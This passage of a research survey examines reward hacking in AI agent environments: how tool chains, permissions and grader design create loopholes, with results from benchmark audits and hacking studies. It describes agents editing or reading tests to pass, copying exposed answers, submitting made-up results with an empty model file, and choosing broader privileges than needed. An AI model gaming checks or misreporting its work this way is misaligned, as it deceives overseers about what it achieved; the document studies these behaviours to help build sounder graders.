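The five editors each have six incoming arrows and three outgoing ones, which gives 5 × 6 × 3 = 90 chains with an editor in the middle. The two test runners each have five incoming and five outgoing arrows, which gives another 2 × 5 × 5 = 50. The agent therefore has 140 chains of three, far fewer than 1,728.

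We next list the effects of each tool and each chain, and mark any chain with an effect that none of its tools has alone. For example, suppose a failed test prints the expected answer. An agent can then use the test runner to get the answers and the editor to store them in the program, which passes without computing anything. Neither tool allows this alone, so we mark every chain in which a test run feeds an edit, which is 80 of the 140 chains.

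All 80 marked chains rely on one loophole, because hiding the expected answers from the test output would stop them all. An honest programmer uses the same chains to fix bugs. If we group tools that do the same job, the 140 chains become five kinds, three of them marked. An experimenter can use the marked chains to decide where to look, but their number is a poor measure of how many loopholes there are.

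### Rules for whole chains

Large tool sets have too many chains to mark by hand. Schneider and colleagues automate a similar job for security. Each tool has a policy that records, among other things, how sensitive its data can be, whether that data may leave the organisation, and which parts of the network the tool may run in. Software combines the policies of all tools in a chain and keeps the strictest value of each entry. If the entries conflict, it blocks the chain before any tool runs.

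The researchers tried this on a catalogue of 32 tools with 16 policies. By default, every tool must have clearance for the most sensitive data in the chain. A looser mode drops that requirement but still stops sensitive data from leaving the organisation.

| Combinations of policies | Number | Blocked by default | Blocked in the looser mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs | 120 | 79.2% | 42.5% |
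| Triples | 560 | 95.5% | 60.5% |

These percentages don't measure how many combinations are dangerous. Of the 95 pairs blocked by default, 91 failed simply because the two policies had different sensitivity levels, and Schneider and colleagues point out that the rates depend on how the catalogue's policies are distributed across those levels. The rate also rises from pairs to triples partly because adding a tool can only make the combined policy stricter, so any triple that contains a blocked pair also fails.

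Their work shows that checking tools in pairs is not enough. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, a second in B and C, and a third in A and C. Each pair has a zone in common, but no zone allows all three.

An experimenter could adapt the method to look for reward loopholes. Schneider and colleagues' software gives each session a sensitivity label that rises when the agent accesses sensitive data and never falls. A similar label for the test answers and scoring code would flag every run in which the agent submits work after seeing either. Some flagged runs would be honest, because an agent can read an answer without using it.

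### Harmless alone, harmful together

Xie and colleagues tested whether agents turn harmless skills into harmful combinations. One part of their benchmark has 150 cases in a simulated environment, each pairing a read-only skill that finds something, such as a device or file, with a skill that acts on things. A trial counts as harmful only if the agent acts on the same target that the read-only skill found. The researchers ran each case five times per condition on nine models.

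| Condition | Average harmful rate |
| --- | --- |
| Control | 0% |
| Finding skill only | 0% |
| Acting skill only | 1.4% |
| Both skills, neutral instructions | 33.6% |
| Both skills, explicit instructions to use them together | 35.9% |

The contrast partly reflects the scoring rule, which makes harm almost impossible with one skill. An agent without the finding skill can hardly act on a target that this skill found. Neutral instructions produced nearly as much harm as explicit ones, which is more informative because it suggests that agents often connected the skills on their own. How often they did so depended heavily on the model, although every model had the same pairs of skills. With neutral instructions, the rate was 0 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.4 percent for GPT-5.4, 48.1 percent for GPT-5.5 and 91.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4.

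In another part of the benchmark, a skill that reviews software endorses a harmful installation before the agent decides whether to proceed. Across five models, the endorsement raised the average installation rate from 1.1 to 83.9 percent. The third part has 118 cases in which an agent must approve or reject a risky request. The approval rate rose from 15.7 percent with unrelated context to 34.0 percent after strong advice from another skill. But related background information alone, with no prescribed sequence of skills, raised it to 27.0 percent, so most of the increase did not require a combination of skills.

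The researchers built these pairs to be capable of harm, so the results don't show how often an ordinary pair is harmful. Xie and colleagues offer a formula for how the risk might grow with the number of chains:

R = 1 − (1 − r)^N,

where N is the number of chains and r is the average chance that the agent follows a chain and causes harm. If r is 0.1 percent, 48 chains give a risk of 4.7 percent and 1,728 chains give 82 percent. Xie and colleagues call this an approximation and don't claim that real failures are independent. In the coding example they plainly aren't, because one change to the test output would affect all 80 marked chains. Adding useless tools also increases N while lowering r, so the formula can't predict the effect of extra tools unless we know how both change.

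Schneider and colleagues cite a study that provides some evidence on ordinary combinations. Automated testing of 20 open-source agent applications, with 998 tools between them, found 365 confirmed vulnerabilities, 302 of which required more than one tool. The applications contain at least about 24,400 pairs of tools within the same application, which is the total if all 20 are the same size. The testing therefore found about 6 single-tool vulnerabilities for every 100 tools, but at most 1.2 multi-tool ones for every 100 pairs. Combinations account for most of the vulnerabilities because there are so many combinations, and the typical pair appears to be harmless.

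The proof in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* assumes that the number of aspects of quality needing evaluation grows with the number of tool combinations. If most pairs of tools add nothing that needs checking, the number of aspects grows much more slowly than the number of combinations.

### Attacks by outsiders and loopholes for the agent

Most evidence about tool counts concerns the security risks that an outsider will manipulate an agent or that data will reach the wrong place. Xie and colleagues, for example, assume an adversary who exploits a path between skills. Their experiments give the agent no reward for the harmful outcome, so the harm they measure doesn't come from reward loopholes.

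A tool count that predicted security vulnerabilities well might still be useless for predicting reward loopholes, because either problem can occur without the other. A coding agent that sends a confidential file to a stranger causes a serious security incident but doesn't pass any more tests by doing so. An agent that copies the answers from an unprotected folder may get full marks without harming any outsider. Some permissions matter for both problems, such as internet access, which can let private data out and published solutions in.

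Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, studied agents' own choices, with no attacker involved. Their benchmark has 544 simulated scenarios, each with three tools that have narrow privileges and three that have broader ones. Any one of the six is enough to complete the task. For example, an agent answering a question about a calendar can use a calendar reader or a tool with access to the whole workspace, including emails and files. The narrow tools sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to privileges, such as a lost connection. The researchers recorded whether, within five turns, the agent used a broad tool before it had tried all the narrow ones.

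Six of the 11 models did so in more than 30 percent of scenarios. The rate was 64.9 percent for Qwen3-8B and below 10 percent for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 chose a broad tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one narrow tool failed and in 35 after two failed.

The number of tools was the same in every scenario, so it can't explain this variation. The kind of privilege mattered more. Qwen3-8B chose broad tools in 87.1 percent of the scenarios where those tools bypassed a safety check, but in 37.4 percent of those where they affected more users or systems than necessary. The results suggest that agents will use permissions the task doesn't require, especially when the narrower tools are unreliable, so an experimenter who adds permissions should check that the original tools still work as well as before. Choosing a broad tool is not a reward loophole here,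 because it earns the agent no extra reward.

### Changing the permissions and keeping the tools

The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* includes an experiment on rewards that compared an ordinary environment with one that had four protections. Agents had the same three tools throughout: a command shell, a Python interpreter and a tool for reading and writing files. Together, the protections cut the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while task success barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. The table shows the effect of each protection on its own.

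| Protection | Exploit rate | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.5% | |
| Stricter evaluation boundaries | 3.8% | 41.5% |
| Reduced file access | 4.1% | 36.9% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% | 32.3% |
| Randomised intermediate outputs | 5.2% | 20.0% |
| All four | 0.8% | 87.7% |

Reduced file access is the clearest test of permissions. It left the agent with a read-only task folder, an output folder and a scratch folder, and removed the grader's metadata. Stricter boundaries moved the grader outside the sandbox and protected its files, but also made the grader reject badly formed answers, so part of their effect may come from a better grader rather than fewer permissions. The tool count is three in every row of the table, so it can't distinguish between the rows.

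The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured exploit rates but did not count the loopholes that each protection closed. Removing access also doesn't remove the inclination to cheat. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that nearly every model still looked for answers in a read-only sandbox that had no network access and contained no answers.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, isolated access to the tests more directly. They took existing programming tasks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions, so passing the tests almost always means cheating. On tasks based on real software repositories, they compared three levels of access:

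- **Editable tests.** When agents could read and change the tests, GPT-5 cheated on 54 percent of tasks and Claude Opus 4.1 on 50 percent, in the version where two tests contradict each other.
- **Read-only tests.** The cheating rate lay between the other two. Agents could no longer pass by changing a test, which was Opus 4.1's main method, but they could still write programs that recognised particular tests.
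- **Hidden tests.** The cheating rate was near zero. Most of the remaining passes seemed to come from programs that tried to allow for unexpected tests.

Each extra permission made more cheating possible, and the two permissions opened different loopholes. Zhong and colleagues enforced the read-only condition by restoring the original tests before scoring, so whether an agent could edit a file mattered less than whether its edits reached the grader. Hiding the tests also made agents do worse on the original, solvable tasks, while read-only access restored their performance.

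*EvilGenie* (2025) shows the same division in a simpler set-up. The agent works in a folder with four files: the problem, a solution template, some test cases and a script that runs them. It may view, edit and run all four, which makes 12 permissions. The loopholes depend on access to two of the four files. The agent can copy the expected answers from the test cases into its program, or edit the test files so that every test passes.

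METR's comparison of two task suites supports the same conclusion, but much less clearly. METR found o3 hacking in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, about 30 percent, and in 8 of 1,087 runs on HCAST, or 0.7 percent. The raw counts make the RE-Bench rate about 41 times the HCAST rate, while METR's figure of 43 matches the rounded percentages. Seeing the scoring function on RE-Bench could have made it easier for o3 to bypass and also given it the idea of doing so.

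METR's search methods may have contributed to the gap between RE-Bench and HCAST, along with the differences in task difficulty and surrounding software. On RE-Bench, METR looked for suspiciously high scores and then read every run in the three task families where it found hacking. On HCAST, a language model picked out suspicious runs for people to review. METR reports that reading every run revealed far more hacking than looking at high scores alone, so the more thorough search on RE-Bench may have widened the gap. Hacking was also unevenly spread within RE-Bench, and on one task o3 eventually hacked in every run.

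### Counting only the permissions that reach the grader

These results suggest counting only permissions that let an agent change the grader, change the grader's inputs other than by doing the task, or see the answers. The permission to submit work doesn't count, because every agent needs it.

The coding agent with twelve narrow tools has a count of 1, because running the tests may reveal expected answers. The agent with the administrator shell has a count of 8. It can read, write and execute files in both the test folder and the scoring folder (6), alter system files that the grader relies on (1), and search the internet for published solutions (1).

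| Measure | Twelve narrow tools | One administrator shell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools | 12 | 1 |
| All permissions | 5 | 18 |
| All permissions, with 30 other users listed separately | 5 | 105 |
| Permissions that reach the grader or the answers | 1 | 8 |

The new count is less arbitrary than a count of all permissions, because it stays the same when we list other users' folders separately or add tools unrelated to the task. It also differs between the two versions of the cleaning robot's room: it is 1 when the robot can cover the camera and 0 when the camera is behind glass.

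However, the count does not detect omitted values. The robot can still break the vases to save time, and a coding agent can still delete someone's backups to free disk space, although neither the vases nor the backups are connected to the grader. The count also does not measure the grader's quality. In one run on the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a statistical model. It read the submission checker, saw that the checker would not load the model, and submitted made-up results with an empty model file. Hiding the checker would have made this weakness harder to find, but an agent could still have exploited it by guessing.

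Permissions also differ in importance. Read access to a complete answer key may matter more than seven minor permissions, so it helps to report whether the count is zero before comparing larger counts. A permission that the count leaves out can still affect the exploit rate. Persistent memory, for example, need not give an agent access to the grader, but *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that when agents had memory that persisted across games, those that began to hack tended to do so again.

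*What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) agrees that reward hacking is easier for an agent with administrator rights, but warns that limiting permissions can make a task hard "in uninteresting ways". It recommends giving agents unrestricted access and designing the task to resist hacking. However, the success rate didn't change in the hardening experiment, which suggests that narrower access need not make tasks harder if the experimenter removes only what the honest solution doesn't need.

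The count has not yet been tested as a predictor of loopholes. The experiments that suggested the idea can't also independently test it, and they measured how often agents cheated, not how many loopholes the environments contained. Their agents also responded strongly to factors that no permission count includes, such as the instructions. On a set of shorter programming problems in *ImpossibleBench*, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 to 1 percent with the same access to the tests.

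### The missing test with irrelevant tools

If the number of tools matters in itself, adding tools unrelated to the task should change the number of loopholes or the exploit rate. No published study appears to have tried this. The main experiments in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* vary difficulty, prompts, memory and the description of the opponent. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* always provides three tools, and Yang and colleagues always provide six.

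*ImpossibleBench* has the closest comparison. On the repository tasks, one version of the agent software let models run shell commands, while a fuller version offered separate tools for shell commands, Python, editing text and thinking. Models cheated more with the fuller version, even though a shell can already run Python and edit files. This is some evidence that tools can affect cheating even when permissions hardly change. But the added tools also improved honest performance. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models cheat more in set-ups like the fuller one because most of their later training used tools.

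Adding an option can also reduce cheating. When the same researchers let agents stop and flag a faulty task for a person to check, GPT-5's cheating rate on the repository tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

A proper control would keep the coding agent's original twelve tools and add, say, 100 more for tasks like looking up the weather or converting units. None of the added tools should reach the grader, the answers or anything else the agent could use to raise its score. The experimenter would also need to track how often the agent solves the task honestly, because 100 extra tool descriptions might distract the model and make the task harder. Running both versions with the tests readable and with the tests hidden would separate the effect of the number of tools from the effect of permission to read the tests.

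## Examining the grader instead of the world

Loopholes may depend more on how the grader scores behaviour than on how complex the world is. The cleaning robot's exposed camera, the test output that prints expected answers and the editable tests in *ImpossibleBench* are all grader weaknesses that can occur in a small environment. If this pattern holds generally, an experimenter who wants to predict loopholes should measure the grader and can largely ignore the rest of the environment.

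### An audit of ten benchmarks

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a tool that uses a coding agent to look for ways of scoring well on a benchmark without doing its tasks. They ran it on ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, with 8,614 tasks between them, in areas such as programming, web browsing, desktop software and network management. An audit has three stages:

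1. The tool maps the benchmark. It finds the scoring code, the task files and every point where something the agent controls enters the grader.
2. It checks the code for eight classes of flaw, with help from standard code scanners, and records how serious each flaw is and which tasks it affects.
3. It builds an exploit, runs it to see what it scores, and removes anything that breaks the rules of the audit.

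The exploits are realistic because the tool has to start the benchmark the official way, change nothing beforehand, and use only the information and actions a model would have during a normal run.

The exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, a mixed collection called AgentBench, the exploit worked on every task in the database part but on less than 90 percent of tasks overall. The table lists the eight classes and the number of benchmarks in which each was a main cause of the result.

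| Class of flaw | What goes wrong | Benchmarks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Poor isolation | The agent and the grader share files or a running program | 4 |
| Exposed answers | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Executed input | The grader runs text from the agent as code | 2 |
| Open-minded judge | A language model that grades the work follows instructions hidden in it | 0 |
| Loose text matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the right words | 1 |
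| Gaps in logic | The grader checks something easier than the task, or skips a check | 1 |
| Misplaced trust | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excess permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | 0 |

Four benchmarks had two main flaws, so the last column adds up to 14. Excess permissions were never a main flaw. Wang and colleagues found that they mostly make other flaws worse. This fits the idea of counting only the permissions that give access to the grader or the answers.

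The size of a benchmark made no visible difference. The nine included both the smallest benchmark, FrontierSWE, with 17 long programming tasks, and the largest, NetArena, with 5,030 network management tasks. But the number of tasks doesn't measure how rich the world in each task is.

The audit is strong evidence that graders have serious flaws, but weaker evidence that the richness of the world doesn't matter. Nine of the ten benchmarks are close to 100 percent, which leaves almost no variation for any property of the world to explain, and none of the ten has a world as simple as the cleaning robot's room. BenchJack also checks only for flaws in the grading, so none of its eight classes covers quirks of the world itself, such as the simulated physics that let a walking robot slide along the ground.

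### Flaws that affect one task and flaws that affect all

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws, or about 22 per benchmark. A language model listed the flaws and the tool built only one exploit per benchmark, so 219 is not a count of working loopholes. The classes of flaw also overlap. Wang and colleagues put the main exploit for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, under misplaced trust in one place and poor isolation in another. If one repair would stop that exploit, it counts as one loophole even though it appears under two classes.

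Most of the flaws affected either a single task or every task. Isolation flaws were fairly few but tended to affect every task. Executed input and gaps in logic were more common, but an exploit usually had to handle each case separately. The number of flaws is therefore a poor guide to the share of tasks that are hackable. In a 500-task benchmark, twenty flaws that each affect a different task make 4 percent of the tasks hackable, while one flaw in the shared grading code can make all of them hackable.

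A flaw that affects every task comes from the machinery the tasks share, so the details of any one task's world can't be responsible for it, though they might well cause a flaw found only in that task. The rival explanation is therefore strongest for shared flaws, and complexity could still matter in task-specific loopholes like those Bercovich and colleagues collected in *Terminal Wrench*.

### When repairs work

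Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent repair each benchmark. Almost every original exploit stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the repaired versions, it found new exploits. The hackable share had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable.

The researchers attribute the difference to the benchmarks' design. In the benchmarks that improved, the agent and the grader were well separated, the scoring followed fixed rules, and the grader read results in a strict format. In the others, the agent could often bypass a repair. For example, when the agent and the grader ran in the same process, changing a few lines of grading code still left the grader within the agent's reach.

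Two more rounds of attack and repair on the four better benchmarks brought the share of hackable tasks below 10 percent on each. After those rounds, BenchJack found no hackable tasks in OSWorld or WebArena, though it may have missed some.

The explanation is plausible, but the researchers identified the four sound designs by looking at how well the first repairs had worked. SWE-bench Pro was one of the four even though its main flaws were poor isolation and misplaced trust. A stricter test would be to rate how well each agent is separated from its grader before attempting any repairs.

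### Tests that accept wrong programs

A grader that the agent can't tamper with can still accept bad work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how often this happens in programming tasks. The audit had Claude Sonnet 4 write code changes that were meant to be wrong but still pass the project's tests, then ran the tests on them. A task counted as hackable if at least one wrong change passed.

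Rajan found that 14 of 49 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, or 29 percent, were hackable. The model hacked nine on the first attempt and five more in two further rounds, in which it could learn from its failures. All 14 belong to two of the benchmark's 12 software projects, so the rate may not hold for the others. Rajan also sampled 20 tasks from R2E-Gym, a collection for training coding agents, and made one attempt at each. Of the 16 tasks that gave a clear result, 4 were hackable. With so few tasks, the true rates could plausibly range from about 17 to 43 percent for SWE-bench Verified and 7 to 52 percent for R2E-Gym.

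Rajan then looked at 134 sets of results that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified. Among tasks that people had rated as equally difficult, the models passed 14 percentage points more of the hackable ones. Weak tests would produce this gap, because they let wrong solutions through. But all 134 submissions attempted the same 49 tasks, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than 134 separate experiments. The hackable tasks also come from just two projects, which may be easier for models.

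Repairing weak tests was difficult. Rajan had a language model write extra tests for the 11 tasks most in need of repair, and a second check by a language model approved the repairs for 10 of them. But 65 of the 105 new tests failed when run on the correct solution. When Rajan discarded the bad tests without replacing them, only 3 of the 11 repairs survived. Letting the model try again raised this to 9.

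Faulty tests do not always create loopholes. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) covers 138 tasks that its model o3 did not reliably solve. At least 59.4 percent of these tasks had serious faults, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. Wang and colleagues cite this result as evidence of the opposite problem, tests that accept wrong solutions.

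OpenAI's later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, reports that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. AI reviewers identified tests that let incomplete work pass as the main fault in 4.1 percent of all tasks, and software engineers did so in 9.4 percent. BenchJack's exploit worked on nearly all of the same benchmark's tasks. The results differ because OpenAI examined the tests and task descriptions, while Wang and colleagues attacked the software that runs the tests, so an experimenter has to examine both.

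### What software research found about size and complexity

Amodei and colleagues compare reward hacks to software bugs. Taken literally, the comparison applies to the grader, because the grader is the program that computes the reward. The comparison also depends on the assumption that complexity leads to bugs, which software researchers have tested for decades.

Many early studies found that complicated code had more faults. El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel (1999), in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics*, argued that most of these studies had overlooked length. Longer code tends to score higher on complexity measures and has more places for a fault. They illustrated the problem with invented figures for 220 classes, the units that make up many programs. A class is "coupled" if it depends on other classes.

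| | Highly coupled | Less coupled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large classes with a fault | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Small classes with a fault | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |
| All classes with a fault | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |

In the bottom row, coupling looks like an excellent predictor of faults. Among classes of similar size it makes no difference at all.

The researchers then examined 174 real classes from a telecommunications program, 70 of which had caused failures for users. Seven complexity measures had enough data to analyse. Five seemed to predict faults when tested alone, but none did once the analysis included the number of lines of code. For example, an increase of one standard deviation in a measure based on the number of functions in a class multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.74 before the adjustment for size and by 0.80 afterwards, which is statistically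 indistinguishable from no effect. That measure's correlation with size was 0.88. At that level of correlation, 174 classes are too few to separate the two effects well, so complexity could still have a modest effect of its own.

Tahir and Xiao (2021) reviewed this work and found that a 2014 study had reached the same conclusion for most such measures. Both groups recommend controlling for size before deciding that a measure predicts faults.

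Evanco (2003) disputed this advice in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, arguing that a confounding variable has to come before the variable it confounds, and that size does not come before many of the complexity measures. If a complicated design makes the code long, then length is part of how complexity causes faults, and holding length constant would hide a real effect.

Security vulnerabilities resemble reward loopholes more than ordinary bugs do, because someone has to find and exploit them. Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, tried to predict which files in the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel had vulnerabilities. They used 28 measures of how complex the code was, how often and how much it had changed, and who had worked on it. They counted a prediction as successful if it caught at least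 70 percent of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged no more than 25 percent of the rest.

Complexity measures did worst. On the Linux kernel, models that used only these measures missed the target in all 100 trials, whereas models based on the history of changes or on developers' activity met it in more than half. On Firefox, the complexity models flagged 22 to 34 percent of the files, but those files held 74 to 85 percent of the code. The models mostly picked the longest files, so a security team that used them would have saved little or no reading compared with choosing files at random.

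In both projects, at least 24 of the 28 measures showed a statistically significant difference between vulnerable and other files. But vulnerable files were so rare that fewer than 5 percent of the files that any model flagged had a known vulnerability. A measure of environment complexity could likewise differ clearly on average between environments with and without loopholes, yet be of little use for judging any single environment.

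Manadhata and Wing's attack surface measures how much of a program an outsider can reach, including the functions an outsider can call, the channels that connect the program to the outside, and the data that passes between the two. Of two file-transfer servers compared, the first had the smaller attack surface for functions and the larger one for data, and the two were equal for channels. Which server is safer therefore depends on the weight given to each part. The researchers checked the measure against the number of reported vulnerabilities, but two programs are far too few to establish a correlation.

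The idea applies well to graders if we treat the agent as the outsider. A long grader that reads one sealed file may be safer than a short one that reads ten files the agent can edit. The size problem also applies. Counts of tools, files and state variables probably all rise with the amount of code in an environment, so a correlation between any of them and loopholes could simply reflect a longer grader.

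### How to measure a grader

Four measurements cover most of what these studies found to matter:

1. Count the lines of code that turn the agent's finished work into a score. Leave out general-purpose libraries, and report the instructions for any language-model judge separately.
2. List everything the grader reads, such as files, sensor readings and the output of other programs. Count the inputs that the agent can influence, and then those it can change without doing the task.
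3. Record whether the agent and the grader share a process, a file system or a machine, or whether the grader works elsewhere on a copy of the agent's output.
4. Write the specification as a list of separate requirements before reading the grader's code. For each one, make a solution that violates only that requirement and see whether the score falls. The share of requirements for which it falls is the grader's coverage.

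Two quick checks catch some obvious errors in a grader. An agent that does nothing should score zero, and the correct solution should get full marks. Wang and colleagues include the first check in their 30-question checklist for benchmark designers. Most of the extra tests in Rajan's audit would have kept the correct solution from getting full marks.

The cleaning robot's grader needs only a few lines of code, and the designer has six requirements, one for each corner and each vase.

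| Version of the room | Inputs the robot can change without cleaning | Camera within reach | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1 | Yes | 4 of 6 |
| 50 by 50 grid | 1 | Yes | 4 of 6 |
| With one vase | 1 | Yes | 4 of 5 |
| Camera behind glass | 0 | No | 4 of 6 |
| Camera behind glass, with a penalty for broken vases | 0 | No | 6 of 6 |

The count of permissions that reach the grader (second column) detects only the camera loophole, and the count of coupled variables (last column) detects only the missing vases. Enlarging the grid changes nothing in the table, which is the correct result.

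Full coverage doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If the penalty were one point per vase, the score would fall whenever the robot broke one, so the grader would pass the coverage test. But in a long episode the robot loses 4 points by taking the detour that spares both vases, so it would still score higher by taking the fastest route and accepting the penalty.

Coverage also depends on how finely the experimenter divides the requirements. If the four clean corners count as one requirement and the two whole vases as another, the original room's coverage falls from 4 of 6 to 1 of 2. Publishing the list of requirements lets others recalculate coverage with a different division.

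Lines of code are the hardest of the four measures to interpret. More code gives more room for mistakes, but a grader may be long because it checks more. The protections in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, for example, presumably made its grader longer but sharply reduced exploits. Length is most useful for checking whether another measure predicts loopholes only because it increases with the grader's length.

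### Whether richer worlds need more complicated graders

Defenders of the original hypothesis can reply that the two explanations are the same. A richer world has more outcomes to check, so its grader needs more code and more inputs, which bring more flaws. If the cleaning robot looks after ten rooms instead of one, the grader runs the same few lines of code for each room, but it needs ten cameras, which gives the robot ten lenses it could cover. The designer probably also cares about more things in ten rooms, and coverage will fall unless someone adds a check for each of them. Rajan's results suggest that many of those extra checks would be wrong at first.

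El Emam's group and Evanco had the same dispute. If rich worlds lead to complicated graders and complicated graders have loopholes, then comparing only environments with equally complicated graders would remove the effect the hypothesis predicts. But if designers happen to use longer graders in richer worlds for some unrelated reason, leaving the grader out of the analysis would make richness look more harmful than it is. We can't tell which is true from the loophole counts alone. It helps to know whether the designers added code because the world required it.

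The repair experiment gives some reason to think the link between rich worlds and weak graders is avoidable. OSWorld simulates a whole desktop computer and WebArena a set of working websites, yet these were the two benchmarks where the hackable share fell to zero. SWE-bench Verified involves only changes to existing code, and its repairs failed. How well the agent was separated from the grader seems to have mattered more than how much the agent could do. In the ten-room example, a designer who puts every camera behind glass can add rooms without giving the robot another lens to cover.

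But all ten benchmarks, including those two, had serious flaws at release. A rich world may make it harder to build a sound grader on the first attempt, even if it doesn't make it impossible to build one eventually. An experiment that starts with repaired graders would miss this effect.

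## How to test a measure against loophole counts

To test whether a measure of complexity predicts loopholes, an experimenter has to vary the measure, keep everything else the same, and count the unplanned loopholes. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to do all three. *MONA* comes closest, because it varied grid size separately from the number of boxes needed to block a camera, but its researchers designed the loophole. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* and the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* vary difficulty and try to keep the loopholes the same, which suits a study of exploit rates.

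A full test would take five steps:

1. Choose the outcome and write down the rule for counting it.
2. Build families of environments in which one measure varies.
3. Within each family, keep the task difficulty, the grader, the agent and the search effort the same.
4. Compute the measures, then have people who don't know the results count the loopholes.
5. Fit a model to some of the families and use it to predict the counts in the rest.

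### Choosing and counting the outcome

Exploit rates are easier to collect than counts of distinct loopholes, but they depend heavily on which kind of loophole is available. Roth and colleagues ran four models on their own benchmark and two others. All four models hacked at least 78 percent of the tasks on *ImpossibleBench* and at most 2 percent on *EvilGenie*. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on Roth and colleagues' benchmark and least often on *ImpossibleBench*. An experimenter who used exploit rates could therefore get opposite results from two kinds of loophole.

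One way to count distinct loopholes is to repair each one before looking for the next. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) describes a method in which one AI agent attacks a task, another repairs the weakness, and the attacker then has to find a new one. The number of successful attacks is a minimum count of the loopholes, since a broad repair may close several at once.

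The experimenter also has to confirm that each exploit avoids the task. Rajan first reported that 14 of 49 programming tasks were hackable, the 29 percent given earlier. In a later version of the paper, Rajan compared every passing program change with the project's own fix. On three of the 14 tasks, every passing change was the correct fix, so the corrected figure is 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent.

Whoever counts the loopholes shouldn't know the measures' values, because someone who expects large environments to have more loopholes may look harder there. Hiding the values completely is impossible, since searchers can see that an environment is large. But the searchers don't have to know the hypothesis, and the people who decide whether two exploits use the same loophole can work from descriptions that leave out the environment's size. The measures should also be final before the search begins.

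### Building the families

*GameReplica* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents recreate games, builds five versions of each game and marks each of five structural properties as "increase" or "fixed". These records are useful because they make the source of any added difficulty traceable. However, the complexity of the rules, the number of states and the effort needed to solve the game all rise together across the five versions. To test one measure, an experimenter would instead mark that measure as "increase" and everything else as "fixed".

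A generated scale may also measure the wrong thing. In *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), an agent crosses a grid with burning tiles. The complexity of an environment E is

c(E) = 1 − P_E / P,

where P is the number of routes that go only down or right, and P_E is the number of those that avoid the fire. A 4 by 4 grid has 20 such routes, so a score of 0.7 means that fire blocks 14 of them. This scale is precise, but a higher score makes the honest task harder. Exploit rates could rise along it even if the number of loopholes stayed the same.

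For agents with tools, the *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) measures complexity by the number of tools and how densely they connect. Its method adds a tool only once all the tools it depends on are in place, so that the environment still works. An experimenter who changes the number of tools can hold either the density or the average number of connections per tool fixed, but not both. With 20 tools there are 380 possible connections, counting each direction separately, so a density of 10 percent means 38 connections, or about 2 per tool. With 40 tools, the same density means 156 connections, or about 4 per tool.

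Additions that look harmless can change the difficulty too. In *Proof-of-Use* (2025), the research agent DeepResearcher did substantially worse when given one extra tool that was irrelevant to the task. The experimenter should therefore measure the rate of honest success on every variant and set in advance how much that rate may differ within a family. In small environments, an easy first check is Osei's method of running a hand-written honest policy and a hand-written exploit on every layout.

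Holding the agent fixed means holding its settings fixed too. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models exploited flaws more often when they used more reasoning effort, so the same model at two effort levels is in effect two agents.

An experiment that uses the same grader for every variant can't show whether more complex environments tend to get worse graders. In a second version of the experiment, a different designer could write a grader from scratch for each variant. If loopholes increase with complexity only in this version, the graders are the likely reason.

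### Three variants of the cleaning robot's room

Before paying for a large experiment, it is worth checking whether each measure responds to the right changes in a small environment. Take the room with the camera behind glass, and count only ways of faking a clean room as loopholes. This room has none. Then make three variants, each with one change:

- **An irrelevant variable.** A clock with 100 possible readings hangs on the wall.
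- **An irrelevant action.** The robot gets a button that does nothing.
- **An action that reaches the camera.** The glass comes off, and the robot can cover the lens.

| Measure | Starting room | Clock | Useless button | Camera cover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reachable states | 3,072 | 307,200 | 3,072 | 6,144 |
| Actions | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Unconstrained variables | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Coupled variables | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
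| Fewest links from an action to the reward | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Effects the robot can cause | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Actions that reach the grader's inputs without cleaning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Requirements the grader checks | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| **Ways to fake a clean room** | **0** | **0** | **0** | **1** |

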